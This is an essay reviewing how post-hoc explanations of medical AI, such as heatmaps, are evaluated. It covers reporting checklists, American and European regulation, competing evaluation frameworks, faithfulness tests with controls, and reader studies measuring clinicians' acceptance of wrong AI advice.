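Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation need not reproduce a model's exact reasoning to be worthwhile. They say it can still help users understand how the system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, and help doctors justify their decisions. The claim about behaviour is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking users to predict when a model will fail. Experiments so far give little support to the claim about accuracy. The claim about justification is the most doubtful,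 because an explanation that misdescribes the model can make a decision sound justified when it is not.

### Different uses need different proof

In *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022) propose minimum standards based on what each group in healthcare needs. This approach also helps to clarify the debate, because an explanation can be good enough for one use and unsafe for another.

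| Use | Question | Proof that the explanation is fit for it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | What might the model be relying on? | Its leads hold up when developers alter the suspected feature, and it finds shortcuts planted on purpose |
| Bedside checking | Should a doctor believe this diagnosis? | With it, doctors reject more wrong diagnoses and still accept the right ones |
| Informing patients | What does the result mean for this person? | Patients understand it correctly, and any advice rests on evidence about causes |
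| Audit | Does the model fail or disadvantage some groups? | It exposes known faults, and its findings agree with results for each group |

Explanations need the least proof when they are used for debugging, because developers can test each problem an explanation suggests, as the COVID-19 team did by swapping side markers. Cinà and colleagues point out that developers can also discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a clinical trial. The greater danger is that a team may stop looking for flaws after seeing a clean-looking map.

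Checking a diagnosis at the bedside requires the most from an explanation. Cinà and colleagues largely accept that explanations of images fall short here, because a map shows a location but not what the network recognised there. They think explanations of patient records are easier to check, since a doctor knows what a glucose level means. But the simulated kidney patients show that even familiar features can mislead.

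A doctor can have good reasons to accept a model's advice without an explanation of the model. Sánchez reports on a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting AI advice, other than that the system produced it, and that they record that reason. The reason could be the patient's symptoms, a second reading of the film or the model's tested accuracy on similar patients.

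Amann and colleagues worry that a system designed to prolong survival will not suit a patient who would rather suffer less, and they think explanations could reveal the mismatch. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is a lack of choice, which a doctor can remedy by presenting several treatments with their risks, even if the algorithm stays opaque. An explanation could also do direct harm, since a patient who learned that insulin had raised their risk score might stop taking it. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests at all. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, are more hopeful that explanations can help doctors and patients talk to each other, but find current methods somewhat unsatisfactory.

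The best-known audit of a medical algorithm found racial bias without access to the algorithm's internal workings. As Sánchez reports, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied 49,618 patients scored by a commercial program that selected people for extra care. The program used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

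To find racial bias in an algorithm that predicted spending, investigators had to compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. Yoon and colleagues (2021) argue that the investigators, who relied on detailed data and some creativity, would have had an easier time if they could have seen the algorithm's reasoning. That might not have helped much with this kind of fault, because the algorithm predicted spending accurately and a faithful list of the features behind each score would have explained only that prediction.

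## Why explanations are so often left unevaluated

Researchers have suggested several reasons why developers publish explanations without testing them, including the difficulty of the tests and the lack of rules requiring them. The evidence for these reasons is mostly indirect, because reviewers counted what appears in published papers but did not ask researchers why they left tests out. A proposed cause can therefore fit the counts without having been shown to affect what researchers do.

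### No record of the model's reasons

Researchers can check a cancer diagnosis against a biopsy, but they can't check an explanation of a deep network in a similar way, because no record exists of which features drove the network's output. Ud Din and colleagues count this lack of an objective ground truth among the obstacles to better evaluation, and describe explanations as inherently subjective.

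Whether an explanation is faithful to the model is an objective question, even if its clarity may be subjective. The pneumothorax network either relied on the chest drain or did not, however hard it is to find out. Comparing the explanation with a radiologist's outline of the collapsed lung cannot show which is true, because it tests only whether the explanation is plausible.

The missing record makes faithfulness scores hard to check, but it may not stop researchers from testing. Some tests work without it, such as scrambling the network's weights or planting a shortcut in the training images. A study of usefulness needs only the correct diagnoses, which developers already have for their test images. So although the missing record keeps any faithfulness test from being conclusive, it does not explain why so many teams run none.

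### Competing definitions and measures

A team that decides to test an explanation must choose what to measure, and the field offers little agreement. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give three reasons for this:

- Researchers define the qualities of an explanation, and the ways to measure them, in many different ways. New frameworks tend to summarise or redefine these qualities instead of adopting existing definitions.
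- Nobody has made clear which qualities matter most. Most papers measure understanding, trust and performance.
- Frameworks sort the qualities into groups without saying which ones to measure for a particular system and its users.

The team presents these reasons as its belief, but its comparison of frameworks supports the first. Each of the seven earlier frameworks and surveys in the comparison proposes its own set of properties. Only the team's new framework reuses existing definitions, which come from a previous paper by the same lead author.

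It is less certain that this disagreement leads anyone to skip testing. A team might avoid a faithfulness score because a reviewer could prefer another. But a team with ten scores to choose from could report the one that favours its method, which would produce more tests, though less reliable ones. Nobody has measured which happens more often.

A lack of software cannot be the whole cause either. Free toolkits that compute many faithfulness and consistency scores have existed since at least 2022, so researchers do not have to program every test themselves. Yet none of the 61 dental studies from 2022 to 2026 formally tested faithfulness. Confusion may still play a part, because researchers who use a toolkit must still decide which score to trust and what should replace the hidden pixels.

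### Clinicians' time

Reader studies are expensive because they take many hours of specialists' time, while a deletion test takes none. If ten radiologists each read 100 films twice, once with an explanation and once without, and spend two minutes on each reading, the readings take about 67 hours in total, not counting recruitment or analysis.

The small size of most studies is consistent with clinicians having little time to evaluate explanations. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, reviewed 42 studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. Of the 41 studies for which they break down participant numbers, 25 had ten or fewer participants. The reviewers attribute the small numbers to clinicians' heavy workload, but they call this general knowledge and did not measure it.

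Their figures on cases support the idea less well. They write that most studies showed each participant up to ten cases, but in their breakdown only 13 of the 41 did so, while nine showed more than 50. Some teams evidently persuaded clinicians to review many cases. The cost of that work is almost unknown, because 38 of the 42 papers do not discuss payment. Of the other four, two used volunteers, one offered co-authorship and one stated an amount.

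A shortage of clinicians can explain why reader studies are few and small, but not why computational tests are missing. In the 102 medical imaging works counted earlier, computational metrics were much more common than physicians' judgements, as one would expect if clinicians' time were the main constraint. In dentistry, however, experts often reviewed the explanations, while no team ran a formal faithfulness test, which a computer could have done overnight.

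### A heatmap that looks like a result

Once a network is trained, free software can produce a Grad-CAM map with a few lines of code. The coloured picture seems to show that the network used the relevant part of the body to make its prediction. Authors, reviewers and editors may accept it as an illustration of a finished model, although it is another output that should be tested.

Journals and conferences may accept untested heatmaps, since they already publish experiments with little evidence. Of the 42 studies that Babakov and colleagues examined, 37 clearly show what the explanation looked like, usually with a screenshot, but most describe the interface used in the experiment only in words. Sixteen evaluated an explanation without comparing it with anything else. Although the studies involved medical professionals, 29 did not test whether their results were statistically significant, including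 15 of the 21 that reported a positive effect.

None of this shows what reviewers were thinking. Some may have asked for a test and accepted the authors' reasons for not running one. Some authors may also have tested a heatmap, obtained a poor result, and published the heatmap without mentioning the test. Readers couldn't distinguish such a paper from one whose authors never ran a test, so the surveys may overstate how often testing is neglected and miss how often poor results go unreported.

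### Where developers and clinicians publish

Engineers and doctors may not read each other's work. Of the 51 clinician-centred studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, only 12 appeared in journals read mainly by practising clinicians. The reviewers suggest that this may add to the gap between developing explanations and using them in hospitals. They also believe that developers often bring clinicians in only after designing the explanation, when it is too late to build the study around a clinical question.

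The count of 12 is a measurement, but the rest is interpretation. All 51 studies involved clinicians, so the count cannot show that publishing in computing journals leads anyone to leave clinicians out. A paper's journal is also a poor guide to who worked on it, since doctors can co-author papers in computing journals. The two groups also seem to be working together more often. The review found two clinician-centred studies from 2019 and 23 from 2025, although studies at low risk of bias remained rare.

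*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025) examined how completely 421 imaging studies reported the items on the CLAIM checklist, and found no significant difference between radiology or imaging journals and other outlets. Studies in journals with higher impact factors reported more completely, which may reflect stricter editing or more experienced authors. These results do not support the idea that a clinical readership is enough to make papers more thorough, though they concern reporting in general and are only weak evidence about explanations in particular.

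Separate publishing is also a poor explanation for the lack of faithfulness tests. Computer scientists invented these tests, so papers in computing journals should be the most likely to include them.

### What reporting checklists require

A reporting checklist sets out what authors should describe in a paper. Journals can require one, but Koçak and colleagues note that radiology and imaging journals rarely require checklists specific to AI.

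CLAIM has the most direct requirement. The current version, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, is by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) and a panel of 72 volunteers. Under item 31, authors who used a method for explaining or interpreting a model's results should describe it, give its settings, and describe "how these methods were validated in the current study."

The wording does not specify what counts as validation, so a team could comply by writing that a radiologist had looked at the maps and found them sensible. Elsewhere in the same document, the CLAIM team discourages the word "validation" because it is ambiguous. Authors may also mark any item "no" or "not applicable", and the team encourages but does not require them to give a reason.

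The other main checklists have no such item:

- TRIPOD+AI is for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items, none of which concerns explanations.
- STARD-AI is for studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI. More than 240 people took part in its development, according to Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. None of the 40 items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* mentions explanations. Item 23 covers analyses of errors, bias and fairness, but only "if undertaken".
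- DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies of decision-support systems in clinics. It covers how the system presented its output, how usable people found it and how often they agreed with it. Authors could report an explanation's effects under these headings, but no item singles explanations out.

The omission from TRIPOD+AI is unlikely to be an oversight. Its developers drew candidate items from several older checklists, including the original CLAIM, which had an item on explanations. Three of the co-authors, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, have argued that current explanation methods cannot justify decisions about individual patients. People who hold that view might prefer not to encourage explanations at all. But 200 people completed the second of the two surveys that shaped the list, so the views of three co-authors alone cannot account for the omission.

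Because the STARD-AI checklist leaves out explanations, an author can add a heatmap to a diagnostic accuracy study, follow the checklist in full and never say whether anyone tested the heatmap.

### Whether checklists change what researchers do

CLAIM has included an item on explanations and their validation since 2020, so compliance with that item gives some idea of what a voluntary request achieves. Koçak and colleagues found that at least half of the studies to which the item applied did not report it. Reporting became somewhat more common from 1997 to 2024 (rank correlation with publication year 0.222), but there was no trend among studies published after CLAIM appeared (−0.002).

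These results suggest that the checklist changed little, but more than half of the 421 studies (222) came from a single review of brain tumour detection. A study may also have omitted the item because it had no explanation to test. However, the researchers counted partly reported items as reported, so a paper that named Grad-CAM but never tested it could have passed. The share of studies that validated an explanation may therefore be well below the share that reported the item.

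*AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025) found an even lower rate, with 12.9 per cent of 325 studies reporting the CLAIM item on explanation methods. The paper also scored the studies against FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI that includes the evaluation of explanations. The studies averaged 4 per cent of the available marks on the guideline's two items about explainability.

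These low scores do not show that researchers ignored the guideline, because all of the studies appeared before the final version of FUTURE-AI and some are older than CLAIM. In addition, 68 per cent used hand-defined features, such as a tumour's shape or texture, with conventional machine learning. Researchers using these methods may have felt less need for an explanation than developers of deep networks.

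A smaller review suggests that researchers can follow most of a checklist and still omit this item. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), which concerns inflammation around dental implants, the studies complied with an average of 73.3 per cent of CLAIM and at least 67.5 per cent, but only one reported an explanation method.

More guidance may not help unless someone enforces it. Researchers already have a 14-item checklist for evaluating explanations, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025). A review of AI checklists, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026), notes that the effect of STARD-AI will depend on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. There is some reason for patience, because long-term studies of STARD, the checklist that STARD-AI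 builds on, found slow but significant improvements in reporting.

### What American rules require

Unlike checklists, which apply to papers, regulation applies to products. American and European rules both contain some version of a requirement that companies provide information about how their software reaches a result, but neither clearly requires proof that an explanation matches what the software does.

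In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". The principles are not legally binding. They also allow for a company having no account of its device's logic, and they set no test of accuracy for companies that do provide one.

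The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains which decision-support software American law exempts from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. This gives companies a strong reason to provide some kind of explanation.

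But the same law's exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a network that detects pneumothorax remains a medical device no matter how good its heatmaps are. The condition matters more for software that works on patient records, but its purpose is to let a doctor judge the recommendation independently. A company can help the doctor do so by describing the inputs, the general method and the supporting evidence. It does not have to measure whether a list of influential features is faithful to the model.

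General device law may still affect explanations indirectly, because a company has to support the claims it makes for its product. A company that sells a heatmap as a way to locate lesions can expect to be asked how often the map finds them, though a map could pass that test without being faithful to the model. If the company presents the same map only as an aid to understanding, its claim is vaguer and harder for a regulator to test.

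### What European rules require

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if European device law requires an independent body to assess it. Most diagnostic software meets both conditions.

Article 13 requires such systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The company must also assess, in its technical documentation, which technical measures users need to interpret the output.

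None of these provisions expressly requires a company to measure the faithfulness of an explanation. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but for the AI system as a whole. A regulator could argue that Articles 13 and 14 implicitly require this measurement, because nobody can interpret an output correctly using a misleading heatmap. The wording allows that argument but does not settle whether it is correct.

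Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it will rarely help a patient who has received a diagnosis. It covers high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits, whereas medical devices are classed as high-risk through the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Annex III does include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, so a decision based on such software could give a patient this right. Even then, the hospital would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not which pixels or measurements had produced the score.

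A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I. Medical devices are in the second group, so the later date applies to them. That date could still come to matter much less, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

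These legal duties cannot have had much influence on the testing that surveys have counted so far, because they have not yet taken effect for medical devices and most of the surveyed papers describe research models that no company was selling. For those papers, the demands of journals and reviewers matter more than the law.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

This ranking of the reasons so many explanations are never formally tested is a judgement, and it starts with the best-supported cause.

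| Cause | State of the evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Journals and regulators seldom require a test | The texts of the rules show this directly, but its effect is inferred | Compare journals that start to require a faithfulness test with similar journals that do not |
| Reviewers and editors accept a heatmap as an illustration | Published papers show that they accept weak evidence, but their reasons are inferred | Send reviewers the same manuscript with a tested map, an untested map or no map |
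| Nobody has a record of the model's reasons | The lack is certain, but some tests do not need the record | Give teams images with planted shortcuts and see whether more of them test faithfulness |
| Clinicians' time is scarce | Small studies fit this cause, but hardly any papers report costs | Pay for a shared panel of clinicians and count the additional reader studies |
| Definitions and measures compete | The disagreement is well documented, but its effect on testing is a matter of opinion | Fix one set of measures for a public competition and see whether the entrants keep using it |
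| Developers and clinicians publish apart | One count supports it, without a comparison group | Compare similar papers with and without clinicians among the authors |

The order of these reasons depends on the kind of test. For reader studies, clinicians' time would probably come first, because even a team that wants to run one may not be able to get enough of it. For faithfulness tests, it would come near the bottom.

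The top two causes are also hard to separate. If a journal required a faithfulness test, its reviewers would change what they accept, so a rise in testing would not show which of the two causes had kept researchers from testing before. It would show that demand matters, which is more useful to know, because better metrics and more toolkits will do little by themselves if weak demand is the main cause.

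A survey of authors would be cheaper than any of these experiments. Researchers could ask authors whose recent papers contain an untested heatmap whether they considered testing it, what stopped them, and whether they ran a test but left it out of the paper. Authors might not admit to dropping a bad result, so the survey should be anonymous.

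## What a unified evaluation framework would need to include

A journal or regulator requiring tests of explanations would first have to choose the tests. Several research groups have proposed lists of criteria, which overlap more than their different terms suggest. The groups disagree about which test should come first and how much of the evaluation needs clinicians. Each list also omits at least one safeguard that experiments on medical models have shown to be necessary.

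### Four criteria and a reporting card

*Evaluating Explainability*, published in January 2026 by Miguel Lago and three other FDA scientists, is the proposal that comes closest to a test procedure for medical images. It puts four criteria in a fixed order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity (its term for faithfulness) and usefulness. A computer can test the first three on existing images, but testing usefulness takes clinicians' time, so an explanation has to pass the first three tests before any clinician evaluates it.

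Developers report the results on a card that accompanies the product. One part describes the explanation method and its software version, the intended audience and task, the model, the known limitations and failures, and how the developers validated the explanation. The other part gives the scores on the criteria.

Lago and colleagues tried the computed tests on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained a single lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the team knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the X-ray dose, which would be unethical with real patients. The network had learned to find lesions with a radius of 7 millimetres, and the team tested it on 5-millimetre lesions so that it would make some mistakes.

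They compared two heatmap methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures how much each contributes to the output. Eigen CAM shows the dominant pattern in the network's feature maps, regardless of the diagnosis. When they changed the dose or rotated the image, the network's accuracy stayed stable but the heatmaps varied noticeably. Ablation CAM's heatmaps overlapped with the lesions significantly more than Eigen CAM's did, and they judged Ablation CAM more faithful.

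Other developers should not copy every detail of this trial. One of the rotations was 50 degrees, far more than a patient's movement would cause. The fidelity test is also open to question. In one example, the team hid the part of a mammogram that the heatmap ranked highest. The network's prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, which the team took as a sign of higher fidelity. Under the deletion test, which the same paper recommends, the unchanged prediction suggests lower fidelity, because the network could evidently make its prediction without the highlighted area.

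The team did not test usefulness, so the trial cannot show whether either heatmap would help a radiologist. The paper suggests having clinicians do the task with and without the explanation, and counts either better performance or a faster decision as a benefit. Speed alone is a doubtful measure, since a doctor who checks less also decides faster.

*Evaluating Explainability* is research, not FDA guidance. It sets no pass marks, so developers would have to define and justify their own for each application. Its stated aim, in the June 2025 preprint, was to spark a dialogue.

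### Plausibility or faithfulness first

The order of the criteria is a bigger problem than the details of the trial. Suppose the pneumothorax network relies on the chest drain and a heatmap correctly highlights the drain. The heatmap fails on plausibility because it does not match a radiologist's outline of the collapsed lung, so the developers discard it before testing its fidelity. They try other methods until one highlights the lung. The network still relies on the drain, but the developers have discarded the explanation that would have revealed this.

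Lago and colleagues recognise that a heatmap can be implausible because it correctly exposes a flawed model, and they recommend evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently. That advice is hard to reconcile with requiring an explanation to pass a plausibility test first.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, avoid the problem by making faithfulness, which they call truthfulness, a condition for testing plausibility. They based five criteria on a study with 30 neurosurgeons, their own pilot experiments and earlier research:

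- Understandability: clinicians can understand the explanation without technical knowledge.
- Clinical relevance: it fits the way doctors reason about a case.
- Truthfulness: it reflects how the model reached its decision.
- Informative plausibility: a doctor's judgement of how sensible it looks helps to reveal whether the decision is right.
- Computational efficiency: it arrives within the time that the task allows.

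Informative plausibility is a stricter standard than overlap with an outline. Heatmaps meet it only if they tend to look sensible when the diagnosis is right and odd when it is wrong.

None of the 16 heatmap methods that Jin and colleagues tested met this standard. Occlusion showed the clearest difference between right and wrong predictions. On brain scans, its maps had a median plausibility score of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the two ranges overlapped too much for a doctor to use them to spot errors. On knee scans, the median was 0.20 for both. Speed also varied widely. Grad-CAM averaged 0.7 seconds per brain scan, while a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling took about 37 minutes.

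*Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* describes a 2026 framework by Savage and colleagues that also starts with technical robustness, then matches the explanation to the task and the user. This order is safer because developers need a better explanation method if a map is unfaithful, whereas they need to investigate the network if the map is faithful but implausible.

### Twelve properties, a toolkit and a checklist

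*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives the broadest list, with twelve properties that an explanation can have to varying degrees.

| Group | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | It is faithful to the model |
| Content | Completeness | It covers much of the model's behaviour |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
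| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | It helps to show why the model did not give another answer |
| Content | Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation are clear |
| Presentation | Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty |
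| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | It agrees with what the user already knows |
| User | Controllability | The user can interact with it |

Some of these properties conflict. An explanation that covers everything a deep network does would be far too long for a doctor to read, so developers have to decide how much completeness to give up for compactness. The list includes no method for making this trade-off.

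Quantus is free software for computing such properties. When Hedström, Weber and colleagues described it in *Quantus* (2022), it had 27 metrics in six groups, nine of them for faithfulness. Its software page now lists more than 35 metrics, none of which involves people.

Hedström and colleagues state that no metric suits every task and that results can depend heavily on the settings, so the software warns users to think about their choices. This warning is justified because the short code example in their paper hides pixels by turning them black, and with that setting, heatmaps of breast MRI scans were almost indistinguishable from a random order.

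Brankovic, Cook and colleagues designed the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* for decision-support systems in general. The first of its 14 items is the purpose of the explanation. Clinicians rate an explanation's relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales. Other items cover the explanation's confidence, whether it captures causes, how developers used it to look for bias, and its limitations. The team calls the checklist provisional and plans a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions to reach a consensus.

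None of the 14 items requires testing whether the explanation matches the model's computation. One item is called "correctness", but for images it means overlap with a region that experts consider relevant.

### The same words for different tests

| Question | *Evaluating Explainability* | Jin and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Quantus | CLIX-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match what the model did? | Fidelity | Truthfulness | Correctness | Faithfulness, randomisation | No item |
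| Does it match expert knowledge? | Plausibility | Informative plausibility | Coherence | Localisation | Coherence, domain relevance, "correctness" |
| Does it stay similar after a small change to the input? | Consistency | No criterion | Continuity | Robustness | Confidence, in part |
| Can people understand it? | Part of usefulness | Understandability | Compactness, composition, covariate complexity | Complexity | Part of domain relevance |
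| Does it help with the task? | Usefulness | Clinical relevance, in part | Context, in part | No metric | Actionability, in part |
| What work do people do? | Clinicians test it last, if it passes the computed tests | Clinicians help to choose its form, and computers can do most of the rest | Optional | None | Clinicians rate it during development and testing |
| What are the pass marks? | Developers set them | None | None | None | They depend on the purpose |

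All five proposals cover agreement with expert knowledge, and all but CLIX-M cover faithfulness, but they use some of the same terms differently. If the pneumothorax network relies on the drain but its heatmap highlights the collapsed lung, the map has high "correctness" under CLIX-M and low "correctness" under Nauta's definition. "Consistency" has three meanings: similar maps for slightly different images in the FDA scientists' framework, identical explanations for identical inputs in Nauta's, and mainly agreement between methods and between versions of a model in CLIX-M. A shared framework would have to define each term by the test that measures it.

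The proposals conflict most over testing with people. Lago and colleagues object that most measurements in Jin's criteria involve a human, which burdens manufacturers and regulators. The objection is only partly fair. Clinicians help choose the form of the explanation, but a computer can measure truthfulness and speed, and can measure plausibility once someone has outlined the lesions. Jin's criteria don't require a study of whether clinicians diagnose better with the explanation. The FDA scientists' usefulness criterion does, so their framework requires less work from clinicians early on but more at the end.

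Nauta and colleagues describe the weaknesses of both user studies and computed scores. User studies tend to favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, and are hard to repeat. They also cannot test every version of an explanation method whose settings can produce thousands. Computed scores are only substitutes for measuring what people understand and do, and some researchers trust them only after studies with people have shown that the type of explanation works.

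These arguments apply to different properties. Surveying more clinicians will not measure faithfulness, because they cannot see what drove a network's output, and a computer cannot measure whether a radiologist will accept a wrong diagnosis. Ratings such as those in CLIX-M measure neither, although they can help developers improve a confusing display. A framework needs computed tests of faithfulness for every explanation, and a study of clinicians' decisions for every explanation they will see.

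*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* reports that no existing evaluation instrument has been validated for both faithfulness and clinical relevance, and that CLIX-M still needs prospective testing in clinics.

### A stated user, purpose and claim

Developers and clinicians often want different things from an explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues with 112 clinicians and developers. The developers wanted to understand the model, treated its training data as the source of truth and hoped to discover new patterns. The clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense, and they relied on the individual patient's circumstances and established medical knowledge. A heatmap showing that a network relies on chest drains would help developers understand the model without giving clinicians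 the kind of explanation they want.

The framework should first require developers to state in writing who will use the explanation, for what decision, and what they claim it does. "Makes the model transparent" is too vague to test. "Marks the areas whose removal most lowers the pneumothorax score" and "helps radiologists reject false pneumothorax reports" can both be tested, but they need different experiments because the first is a claim about faithfulness and the second about usefulness.

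*FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, calls for clinicians to discuss their requirements with developers early in the design. This would also help with the late involvement of clinicians that Ud Din and colleagues describe, because a team that agrees on a clinical question can then design the explanation and its test together.

### Faithfulness tests with controls

A faithfulness score means little without a comparison. Jin and colleagues tracked the network's accuracy as they removed each heatmap's top-ranked features, then repeated the test with the heatmap's values randomly shuffled. The shuffled map contains the same values as the original, so any difference in the accuracy results must come from where those values are located.

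For one brain-scan network, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.18 with the map from Shapley value sampling and 0.87 with its shuffled copy. The map clearly identified features that the network needed. For feature permutation, another method, the areas were 0.75 and 0.74, so the map was no better than its shuffled copy.

On the knee scans, no method did noticeably better than its shuffled copies. All the maps may have been unfaithful, but the test may also have been unable to detect a faithful one. A positive control, a case where the right answer is known, would help distinguish these possibilities. Developers can train a network on images with a planted shortcut, confirm that the network relies on it, and make a map that marks the shortcut. If that map does not do noticeably better than a shuffled one on the removal test, the developers need to fix the test before using it to judge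 explanations.

A positive control cannot replace a test on real images. Jin and colleagues' ranking of the methods on synthetic brain tumours did not significantly match either of their faithfulness rankings on real scans. Their feature-removal rankings on brain and knee scans were not significantly correlated either (correlation 0.24). A developer therefore has to test a method's faithfulness on the product's own network and images, and cannot rely on another team's finding.

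Developers should also run the test that scrambles the network's weights. For plausibility, they need another control, which is the average of experts' outlines from other patients. Only one of eight heatmap methods beat this average on chest X-rays.

Every removal test should replace the hidden input in at least two ways, since the ranking of explanation methods can change with the replacement. Picard and colleagues filled entire images with each replacement, which should leave a network no basis for favoring any class. With most of the replacements they examined, the network still predicted some class confidently. Developers can run the same check on a diagnostic network in minutes and discard any replacement that the network classifies as disease.

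Evaluators should choose the replacements before they see the results. Picard and colleagues warn that someone could pick a replacement to favour a particular method, and readers would have no way to tell. If two acceptable replacements give different winners, the report should state that the test found no winner.

### Realistic scans, patient groups and other hospitals

Consistency tests should change the image in ways that happen in practice. For a mammogram, these include changes in dose within the range the hospital uses, a different scanner, slightly different positioning and image compression. The FDA scientists' dose test does this, but their 50-degree rotation does not. Hospitals could set the limits from their own records, for instance by measuring how much patients' positions differ between repeat scans.

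If the map changes, evaluators should run a second removal test. If the network still relies on the same area, the explanation method is at fault. If it no longer does, the network itself needs to be examined.

Average scores can hide poor explanations for some patients. In the brain-scan experiment by Jin and colleagues, every heatmap method scored higher on plausibility for high-grade tumours than for lower-grade ones. A hospital with a larger share of high-grade cases would therefore report higher average scores than another hospital using the same software.

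Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, propose comparing both the model's performance and its explanations across demographic groups, cancer types and stages, and treatment centres. For imaging, the comparison should also include patients with and without any feature the model is suspected of using as a shortcut, such as a chest drain.

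The framework would also need results from an outside hospital, because explanations that are faithful at one hospital may not be at another. The removal and scrambling tests need no new expert labels, so a hospital could run them on its own films before turning the explanations on.

### A reader study that includes wrong advice

A reader study should compare clinicians who see the AI's diagnosis alone with clinicians who see the same diagnosis and its explanation. If the same clinicians read under both conditions, the order should be random, so that practice does not look like a benefit of the explanation.

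The study also has to measure how often clinicians follow the AI's advice when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong. In an invented example, an AI gives the right diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases, and a clinician who rejects its wrong advice always reaches the correct diagnosis. Without explanations, clinicians follow 85 per cent of the right advice and 50 per cent of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 95 per cent of the right advice and 75 per cent of the wrong advice.

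| Outcome in 100 cases | AI's diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (correct) | 68 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected (error) | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct) | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted (error) | 10 | 15 |
| Total correct | 78 | 81 |

A study that reported only accuracy would record a gain of three cases, but the number of AI errors that clinicians accept also rises from 10 to 15. The explanation has made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI in general and worse at noticing when it is wrong.

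Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the explanation, clinicians reject correct advice in eight fewer cases but accept wrong advice in five more. If accepting wrong advice does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the explanation does more harm than good despite the higher accuracy. That could easily happen if the AI's errors are mostly missed cancers and clinicians' mistaken rejections mostly lead to an extra scan.

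The gain also depends on the AI's accuracy. With the same acceptance rates, the explanation would make clinicians less accurate at any hospital where the AI was right less than about 71 per cent of the time, even if the explanation had passed its reader study elsewhere.

An accurate model rarely gives wrong advice, so researchers should include more of it in a study than clinicians would normally see. They can measure separately how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice, then weight the two rates by how often the AI is right in practice. The wrong cases should be real errors by the model, shown with the explanations it produced for them. An invented error would need an invented explanation, which might make the error easier or harder to detect than a real explanation would.

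Clinicians who see many errors in an evaluation may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the evaluation may underestimate automation bias. Only monitoring in routine care can correct for this.

With the acceptance rates in the example, such a study would need about 670 decisions on wrong advice under each condition to estimate the change to within 5 percentage points. That is 34 clinicians who each see 20 wrong diagnoses per condition. The true number would be higher because the calculation treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same clinician or about the same case tend to be alike.

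### Pass marks, failures and updates

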